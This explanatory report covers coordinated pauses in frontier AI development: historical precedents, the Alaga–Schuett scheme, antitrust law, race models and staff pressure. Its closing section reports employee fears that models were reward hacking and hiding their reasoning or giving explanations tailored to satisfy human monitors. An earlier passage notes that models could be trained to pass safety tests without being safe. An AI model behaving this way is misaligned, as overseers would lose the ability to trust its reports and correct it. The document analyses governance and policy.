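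Mirror bacteria are a more distant danger. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks and DNA uses right-handed ones, while a mirror bacterium would be made of the reversed forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a cell and that many of the natural enemies of bacteria could not attack it, so it might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought building one would take at least a decade, and recommended that nobody try and no funder pay for it unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe.

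This reversed the usual burden of proof at a time when doing so caused little disruption. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up the project. They lost an interesting line of research, but no one had to close a factory or withdraw a drug.

Scientists still disagree about how early to stop. Individual mirror molecules are harmless and might make long-lasting medicines. A mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would make those molecules much easier to produce but would also be a major step towards a whole mirror cell. Some of those who gave the warning would stop before the ribosome. Chemists who want it for drugs think stopping there would give up real benefits to prevent something still far off.

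An AI developer faces a similar choice about how far short of a dangerous capability to stop, but has less control over the result. General training can produce a model that is skilled at hacking as a by-product, whereas biologists looking for a medicine won't make a mirror bacterium by accident.

### Did Asilomar work?

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the 1974 pause, and the guidelines that followed prevented problems while leaving scientists much freedom. No known epidemic came from the research, but that is weak evidence for the precautions, because experience soon suggested that the danger had been small. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the effort as a mistake. Defenders reply that nobody could have known in 1974 that the danger was small, and that acting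 early won public trust. Both views can be right, since a precaution can be reasonable at the time and later prove unnecessary.

The pause is better evidence that scientists can stop together, although the circumstances were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the first people at risk were the scientists' own staff. If all the laboratories waited, none would lose credit for a discovery. Even so, Fredrickson saw the scientists' commitment weakening within two years.

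The rules stayed in force for longer because NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its funding. When the voluntary pause on bird flu research ended in January 2013, Fouchier planned to restart only the work that NIH did not fund, and Kawaoka had to wait for the American rules. Private investors pay for nearly all frontier AI training, so a government that wanted the same control over it would need a means other than withdrawing funding.

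The organisers at Asilomar also kept to the narrow question of how to prevent accidental harm from laboratory experiments. They largely left aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. That helped them agree in four days, since biologists know how to work on containment. Critics complained that a small group of scientists had decided for everyone which risks counted. The omission of weapons was serious because Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was setting up a secret programme to apply the new genetics to germ warfare.

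Finally, there was hardly any industry to resist. Genentech, the first company built on recombinant DNA, opened in 1976, and the race to make human insulin in bacteria soon tested the rules. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene using a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the clones and repeated the work. In 1978 a Harvard team took its experiments on the human gene to a high-security military laboratory in England to comply with the strictest containment rules. Genentech's team, which avoided those rules by assembling the gene from chemicals, won the race.

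In 2008, Berg argued that scientists in publicly funded institutions should agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research. Companies had already dominated AI research for years when frontier AI developers first paused training in 2026.

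## Getting several developers to pause together

Unlike the geneticists who stopped together in 1974, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone in 2026. When OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack, no agreement required its rivals to stop work on similar models. A coordinated pause would fill that gap by having several developers stop together when one of them finds a danger.

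### The scheme in five steps

Alaga and Schuett had worked out how such a pause could run three years earlier.

1. Evaluate: a developer or an outsider tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Pause: when a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer treats similar models the same way, restricts access to any it has already released, and withholds related research.
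3. Notify: the other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. Investigate: the developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably under an outsider's supervision.
5. Resume: work restarts only when the model meets a safety threshold.

Developers can restrict access to a model only if they still control it. Participants would therefore have to stop publishing the weights of frontier models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

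Alaga and Schuett wanted pauses to be rare because each one would be so disruptive. They suggested that restarting might require harder and more varied tests than the ones that triggered the pause, but left the actual thresholds to later research. They compared four ways of dividing up the authority:

| | Voluntary | Contract among developers | Shared auditor | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Developers, outsiders or both | An outside auditor | The shared auditor | An outside auditor |
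| Who notifies the others | Nobody in particular; results become public | The developer whose model failed | The shared auditor | The regulator |
| Who enforces the pause | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers help | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The shared auditor | The regulator, through fines |
| Who permits the restart | Each developer for itself | The developers collectively | The shared auditor | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

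A voluntary arrangement could start at once, but a single company that ignored it might cause the harm the others had paused to prevent. A contract is stronger, though a developer could still pay the penalty and carry on. A legal duty to pause would probably get the most compliance and would give an elected government a part in the decision. Alaga and Schuett wanted this eventually, but expected legislation to take time and companies to lobby for weaker rules.

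In the meantime they favoured the shared auditor, which they thought came close to being both desirable and achievable. One auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every company, and would have less reason than a developer to overlook a bad result. Its access to the models would also help it notice if a company kept working during a pause.

They admitted that developers might not trust one organisation with decisions that could cost them billions of dollars. In 2023 only the evaluation team that later became METR seemed able to do the job. Testing could also be dangerous, since an auditor may have to draw out the behaviour it fears. A company could also train its models to pass the tests without making them safe.

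### An invented case

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sign separate contracts with the same auditor. A model fails the cyberattack test if it takes over a well-defended practice network in at least two of ten attempts. The contracts define a "similar" model as one trained with at least half as much computing power as the model that failed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The auditor tests Alder's partly trained model, which succeeds in four of ten attempts |
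| 2 March | Alder stops the training run, isolates the model and holds back a related research paper |
| 3 March | The auditor tells Birch and Cedar which test a model failed and how much computing power it had used, without naming Alder |
| 4 March | Birch pauses, because its newest model has used 80% as much; Cedar's has used 45%, so Cedar continues |
| 5–24 March | The auditor and Alder trace the skill to training tasks that rewarded break-ins; Alder replaces the tasks and improves its monitoring |
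| 25 March | The auditor lets Birch restart after its model fails to break in during 50 attempts at new tests |
| 8 April | Alder restarts from an earlier saved copy, which has passed the same tests, under safeguards the auditor has attacked |

Alder loses 37 days, Birch loses 21 and Cedar loses none. If Cedar began a month behind Alder, it has now caught up because of how "similar" was defined. Alaga and Schuett left that definition open, listing architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible measures. Computing power is easy to check, but a developer with better training methods can build an equally capable model with less of it.

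A broader definition would catch Cedar but also stop more harmless work. The imperfect test in the earlier example flagged about 9% of models, and half of those flags were wrong. Suppose three developers each test four models a year, and every flag leads to a two-week stop. A developer would lose about five days a year if it paused only for its own flags, and about 16 if it also paused for its partners' flags.

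The notice could instead require each partner to stop for three days while the auditor tests its newest model for the same skill. A developer whose model passed could then resume. That would reduce the expected loss to about seven days, not counting longer stops for models that failed. It would also cover Cedar without anyone having to define "similar", although a single test will sometimes miss a dangerous model.

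The scheme is also open to abuse. Alaga and Schuett worried that a developer that had fallen behind might trigger a pause to catch up, particularly if companies used different auditors. A leader might also trigger one dishonestly to hold back its rivals. Alaga and Schuett proposed transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers, since faking a failure would probably need the help of several teams. It would also help to make the developer whose model failed wait longest, as Alder did, but that would hardly deter a company with little to lose by stopping.

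Finally, a pause could end in a sudden jump in capability. If developers are barred from large training runs but can keep improving their methods on small models, all those improvements will reach the next large model at once. A restart rule could therefore require the auditor to test the resumed model at short intervals, starting well before the point where the last model failed.

### Calls for joint action in 2026

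In June 2026 Anthropic called for developers to have a coordinated option to slow down or pause. The next month Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a plan for the body to test models before release. Testing would be voluntary at first and might later come under binding rules. The body would resemble the shared auditor, but testing before release comes too late to stop dangerous training or internal use.

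OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face then made the subject urgent. On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development.

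The signatories asked for the means to slow down if necessary, not for companies to slow down immediately, though some wanted more. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said developers had to coordinate to survive it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman also said developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare.

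Amodei turned the idea into a three-step plan on 12 September. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He said the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

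The second step requires rivals to act together. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists what the limits might cover: the computing power used for training, the kinds of training run, and the use of AI to improve AI. Companies could also agree on checkpoints, under which a model that showed a certain skill would have to pass certain alignment tests before its developer continued. Such a checkpoint would work like a coordinated pause, with thresholds for stopping and restarting. A standing limit on computing power would be pacing, because it would apply even if no model had failed a test.

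Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed variations of the plan within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and he promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). The clearest commitment in these replies was to embedded evaluators, which a company can admit without help from its rivals.

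Anthropic also acted alone when it postponed its training run and adopted the 14-day wait in November, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports.

### Conditional pledges

Individual researchers can try to coordinate without waiting for their employers. In a conditional pledge, each researcher promises to stop working on frontier models once a required number have signed, so nobody has to give up a job alone.

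Suppose that 100 researchers are considering a pause. Thirty would stop if at least 20 others did, 40 would stop if at least 50 others did, and the remaining 30 would never stop. If everyone waits to see who goes first, nobody stops, because even the most willing want 20 others to stop before them. If a trusted person privately collects and counts the pledges, 70 people can stop at once, because each of them would be joined by 69 others, which satisfies both groups' conditions.

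The person collecting the pledges should keep the names secret until enough people have signed, since an employer might otherwise punish those who sign early. The pledge also needs to define precisely what work it covers and include some way to check that people have stopped. Even then, losing 70 researchers might not stop a company whose models already do much of its research. The threat would be more useful for getting managers to negotiate than for enforcing a pause.

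Companies can make conditional promises too. Anthropic's policy already requires it to match its rivals if all of them have contained the risk of catastrophe. If each company adopted such a rule but waited for the others to meet the condition first, none would act, just as with the researchers. A shared auditor could announce when enough companies had met the condition.

### What competition law forbids

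A promise that depends on what competitors do can conflict with competition (antitrust) law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. A company may slow its own work whenever it likes, but it takes on legal risk when it agrees with a competitor to do so.

American courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Under the per se rule, they condemn some agreements, including price fixing and plain limits on output, without weighing their effects. Lawyers at Holland & Knight warn that a pacing agreement could fall under the per se rule, because companies would be agreeing to limit the quality or pace of what they produce. They doubt that any safety justification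 would then make it lawful. A promise to fund safety research together, with each company still setting its own timetable, would be much easier to defend.

In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for limiting competition. An engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and a trade group could not reopen the question. AI developers can ask Congress to change the law, as the engineers could have done.

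Governments have also acted against companies that worked together to slow a technology. In 1969 American carmakers settled a federal case accusing them of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems for cleaning diesel exhaust, although the companies had not fixed prices. AI developers could fairly object that the carmakers held back a technology that protected people, whereas a pause would hold back a dangerous one. But a judge would need a way to tell the two apart, and the companies are poorly placed to provide it.

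### What rivals may share

Much of what a coordinated pause requires is probably legal. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal commentary, applies the same reasoning to AI. Information about model weaknesses, malicious uses, incidents and defensive techniques resembles the information covered in 2014. Sharing release dates, training investment, unreleased capabilities or the pace of progress is much riskier.

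In the invented case, the auditor's notice of 3 March would be fairly safe because it warned Birch and Cedar of a danger without revealing Alder's name, plans or methods. The promise to stop when the notice arrived is harder to defend, because it limits what each company may develop.

Alaga and Schuett thought that separate contracts with a third party would probably avoid the problem, though they stressed that they were not antitrust experts. They may be wrong, because courts can find that companies conspired through an intermediary without ever speaking to one another. In 1939 the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among film distributors partly because each had accepted the same proposal from a cinema chain, knowing the chain had sent it to the others. Alder, Birch and Cedar would likewise each know that the auditor's other clients had promised to stop.

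A safer arrangement, which Alaga and Schuett also suggest, is for each developer to adopt its own pausing policy without discussing it with the others. The auditor would publish its finding, and each company would apply its own policy. This makes a joint pause less certain, since any company could change its policy on the day of the warning.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. It requires courts to judge such research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages if the partners have notified the government. But it generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict the partners' other research. Developers could rely on it to investigate a dangerous model together, which would help with the fourth step of the scheme, but it would not protect a promise to stop training.

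### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, and that this reduced the value of their subscriptions. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

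*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) sets out the plaintiffs' evidence. They say the companies' coordination began with the July statement, which senior employees of several companies had signed, and mostly took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly answered Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs object to a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. They accept that a company may slow down by itself for safety, and they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

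The subscribers have to prove an agreement. Similar statements on the same day are weak evidence, because rivals may respond alike to the same danger. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that a complaint of this kind must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement. The subscribers could answer that a public invitation followed by quick acceptance looks rather like the film distributors' case. But the distributors changed how they did business, and here it is hard to identify a product delayed by anything said on 12 September. Each pause that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed has an explanation that does not involve the other company.

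SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate the company. That ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had agreed to anything.

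Even a doubtful lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because American law triples the damages in antitrust cases. Suppose 20 million subscribers paid $20 a month and a slowdown made a year's service worth 5% less. Each would have lost $12, for a total of $240 million, so the companies would owe $720 million after tripling. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to avoid even lawful conversations.

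On 12 November four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for going too fast, asking a California state court to stop them from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. A court order stopping all five would largely remove the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the court rather than agreeing with one another.

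### A waiver or guidance

Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and wrote that the government need not take part in talks between companies but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to discuss it with them.

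Altman and Amodei may have had different activities in mind. Existing law allows companies to warn one another about a dangerous behaviour, but it is much more doubtful that it allows them to agree on a limit to training. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by early October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's request was narrower, for a waiver covering conversations.

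Antitrust officials were mostly unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under the previous administration, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern, and the department was considering new guidance.

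In the last weeks of the previous administration, the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors and did not replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which generally favours lighter regulation, urged them to cover AI safety in any new version. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) records that Anthropic had earlier asked regulators to say which safety coordination they permit. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt*, several antitrust experts also wanted the agencies to restore "safe harbours", descriptions of conduct that the agencies would normally not challenge.

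Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. Guidance and letters of this kind are quicker than legislation and easier to correct, and they leave the agencies free to act if safety talks turn into talks about prices. A judge may find them persuasive, but they don't bind the courts or private plaintiffs, so the subscribers could still have sued even if the agencies had approved all of Amodei's plan.

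It is probably best to use guidance for sharing warnings and a statute for stopping work. Alaga and Schuett point to an existing law that might work, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which can protect companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate under a government-sponsored agreement. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic. But using it for this would require a willing administration, and President Trump responded to the September calls by describing the idea that AI would destroy humanity as a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

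### The charge of a cartel

Critics suspect that a joint slowdown would benefit the leading companies whether or not it improved safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects partly to who would be in charge. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new rules would burden small companies most, because large ones can afford to comply. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

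A joint pause could be profitable. Suppose three developers each spend $10 billion a year on training new models, mainly to keep customers from leaving for a better one. If they all agree to halve that spending, each saves $5 billion a year and keeps roughly the same share of customers. A company that halved its spending alone would save the same amount but might lose its customers. The agreement makes it safe for each company to slow down, but it also removes the pressure to improve its products.

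Amodei replies that he would prefer a law to a private arrangement. He called regulation of every American frontier developer the most effective method of pacing, because it would also cover those that refused to cooperate. A legislature would then choose the limits, and smaller companies could argue against them in public. This only partly answers the objection, because companies can lobby for rules that suit them. Ferguson was suspicious of exactly this combination of regulation and exemption.

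Whether the leaders would benefit also depends on what the rules restrict. A testing requirement with a high fixed cost for every developer would protect them. A pause on only the most capable models would weaken their lead, because companies further behind could keep training. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would apply only to frontier models, so it is hard to call every version of a joint pause a cartel.

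The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests another way to separate safety from profit. A law could require every frontier developer to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. Research on new capabilities would slow, but customers would keep their supply of existing models and competitors would share the safety findings. Developers would still benefit commercially by saving money on training, but it would be much harder for them to restrict the supply of existing AI services in the name of safety.

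A private scheme could adopt similar protections. A published test result should trigger each pause, and the agreement should not cover prices or customers. Any developer should be able to join on the same terms, and the leading companies should not choose the auditor by themselves. Each pause should also expire on a fixed date unless the auditor finds in writing that the danger remains. If the developers could agree among themselves to extend it, nobody outside could tell whether they were doing so for safety or to save money.

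## Why firms comply or evade

Suppose that pausing a training run would cost a developer $2 billion and lower the chance of a disaster by 0.2 percentage points. The disaster would cost the company $500 billion and society as a whole $5 trillion. The expected benefit of the pause is therefore $1 billion to the company and $10 billion to society. The company keeps training because pausing would leave it $1 billion worse off, even if its managers are careful and judge the danger correctly. The company would bear the whole cost of the pause, while nine-tenths of the benefit would go to other people.

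A rule that requires the pause changes the company's choice only if the expected penalty exceeds the $1 billion that the company gains by evading. If outsiders detect evasion 25% of the time, the company pays a quarter of the stated penalty on average, so that penalty must exceed $4 billion. It would have to exceed $10 billion if the chance of detection were 10%, but only $2 billion if it were 50%. A fine like the $5.45 million that the NRC proposed over Davis-Besse would be too small to change the company's choice.

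Better evidence of danger could also change the decision. If the managers came to believe that the pause would lower the risk by more than 0.4 points, it would be worth more than $2 billion to the company, which would then stop even if it faced no penalty for continuing.

### Adding a rival

Now suppose that $0.5 billion of the $2 billion is the cost of the delay itself, and the other $1.5 billion is business that moves to a rival that keeps training. Alder and Birch, two of the invented developers from the coordinated pause, face the same choice. Each pause lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.2 points, which is worth $1 billion to each of them. The table gives Alder's result first and Birch's second, in billions of dollars relative to both continuing.

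| | Birch pauses | Birch continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | +1.5, +1.5 | −1, +2.5 |
| **Alder continues** | +2.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Alder gains more by continuing, whether Birch pauses ($2.5 billion rather than $1.5 billion) or continues (nothing rather than a $1 billion loss). Birch is in the same position, so both continue and gain nothing, although each would have gained $1.5 billion if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a mutual promise to pause would not hold without a penalty for breaking it.

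The game changes if one company's pause does little good while the other continues. Suppose a joint pause would lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, because nobody would be building the dangerous model. That reduction is worth $5 billion to each company, so the top-left corner becomes +4.5 for both and the rest of the table stays the same. Alder now does best by pausing if Birch pauses and by continuing if Birch continues. Economists call this an assurance game. It replaces the prisoner's dilemma once a joint pause lowers the risk by more than 0.6 points.

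In the assurance game, each company mainly needs confidence that the other will pause. Alder should pause if it thinks the chance that Birch will pause is above one in three. If a joint pause lowered the risk by only 0.7 points, that threshold would rise to two in three. If an inspector could confirm that Birch had stopped, that might be enough to make Alder stop too, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma that confirmation would not change Alder's best choice.

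Two chief executives have described their position as something like the assurance game. According to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers are weak evidence about which game they are in, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers a joint pause to a joint race and loses nothing by saying so.

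### What the race models assume and find

Economists and AI researchers have modelled this problem in more detail. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much each team minds losing. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

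Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the added risk is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

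With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by what happened when teams knew more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2 and enmity is at its maximum:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
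|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to take risks. But this result depends on each team choosing its safety level once, without being able to respond to what the others do. Information about a rival can't support cooperation in such a model, because there is no later round for teams to reward or punish each other.

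Later work allows companies to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The outcome depends on the size of that risk. Suppose, to put figures on their formulas, that full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits at 20% a year and lowers its rival's at 10%, that safety advances half as fast as capabilities can, and that the risk is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety. Then:

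- below a risk of 5% a year, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not;
- between 5% and 10%, either can last;
- above 10%, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

If safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead, the two boundaries would fall to 2% and 4%. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. But Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden models make pacing harder. If rivals see a model only when its developer releases it, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. In the middle range of risk, pacing can then last only if the delay before rivals see the model is short enough.

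In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh found that an endless race can be self-enforcing even when the danger is high if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. Faster news usually helps, but when firms trust each other only moderately, it can also tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. The 2013 and 2026 models give different advice about transparency partly because the first concerns how close the rivals are and the second concerns whether they have stopped. A pausing scheme should therefore make it easy to check whether a company has stopped, and be more careful about publishing how close the rivals are to one another.

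*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines the effect of one developer stopping alone. In its model, three developers divide their computing power among customers, safety and research on new capabilities. When they race, each devotes 50% to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06%, lengthen the dangerous period from 18 months to 69 and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If only one developer made the same cut, its rivals would reduce their share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. This is about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

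These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition at whatever level made the developers choose 50%. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule would lower the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The developers in the model also earn nothing from serving customers during the race. When Gan required each to use 25% of its computing power for safety, they put the remaining 75% into research and left none for customers, which no real company would do. The more useful finding is that the extra safety work lowered the risk to about 54%, but the developers sped up in response, which undid some of the benefit.

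An experiment with real people suggests that rivalry can matter more than the size of the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) matched participants in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves paid more but raised that player's own chance of a setback. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, and players played no more safely at 90% than at 60%. Their separately measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

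In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players whose opponent had just played unsafely had nearly twice the odds of playing unsafely next, and players who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed, so the findings need to be tested in a new experiment. The 338 people in the analysis were also playing for themselves, while a company has a board, lawyers and staff who can object. Still, the result fits the defence that developers usually give for continuing, that a less careful rival would overtake them.

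### Liability and insurance

A company might pause because the law would make it pay for the harm it caused. In the opening example, the company would have to lose $1,000 billion in a disaster before the pause was worth its $2 billion cost. If the $500 billion loss is everything the company owns, no court can make it pay more, so the threat of lawsuits would not change its decision. Liability works better for smaller disasters. If a pause lowered the chance of a $30 billion harm by ten percentage points, it would be worth $3 billion to a company that had to pay full damages. That is more than the $2 billion cost, so the company would pause.

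Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not excuse them. He also thinks liability is not enough by itself, a view Mowshowitz reports with approval. The opening example supports both positions, because a penalty for evading a pause applies before the disaster, while the company still has money to pay it.

The law can also discourage clear commitments. ZURB reports a lawyer's warning that a company that breaks a very specific safety promise may face a claim for deceptive marketing. A vague promise is therefore safer for the company, but it is nearly useless to anyone checking whether the company kept it. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to publish a stop threshold, so that staying vague would also carry a legal risk.

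Insurers could in principle reward a pause with a lower premium. But if the pause lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, a fair discount is 0.2% of the amount insured. An insurer would have to cover $500 billion of harm to other people to supply the missing $1 billion. American nuclear operators must carry $1.06 billion of cover, and the discount on that would be about $2 million. Insurers would have more influence by threatening to refuse compulsory cover, as in the nuclear industry.

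### Staff

Developers compete for a small number of researchers, and losing them can cost more than a short delay. In the opening example, the company would pause if continuing drove away people whose departure would cost it more than $1 billion. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

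Several people responsible for safety or ethics had left OpenAI by the time of its summer pause, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, an outsider who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that he thought even more researchers would have left without the pause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that concerns from OpenAI's researchers contributed to the company's decision in September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

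An employee's warning is more persuasive when the employee gives something up to make it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling" with people's lives, according to Fortune (2026). He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. But he feared that pressure to race would eventually make it skip steps in oversight. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does not show that Anthropic had broken a rule. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

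Companies may keep developing AI even when their employees are worried about it. Another researcher, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the most senior employees were the most concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If that is right, the people with the most power to pause already believe AI is dangerous, but fear of a rival keeps them from pausing, as in the two-by-two table.

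The fears became much more public on 24 November, when Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that their companies' strongest internal models were safe to release. They worried that reinforcement learning was teaching models to cheat for rewards, and that models were hiding their reasoning or giving explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. Some thought the companies could solve the problem, and others wanted training to stop. Some feared that executives would put profits first.

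In IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

Two dozen sources are enough to establish that serious concern existed in both companies, but not how common it was, since worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The report can't have caused the postponement Anthropic announced six days later, because the company had already disclosed a delay in its October prospectus. Earlier pressure from staff may have contributed to the delay.

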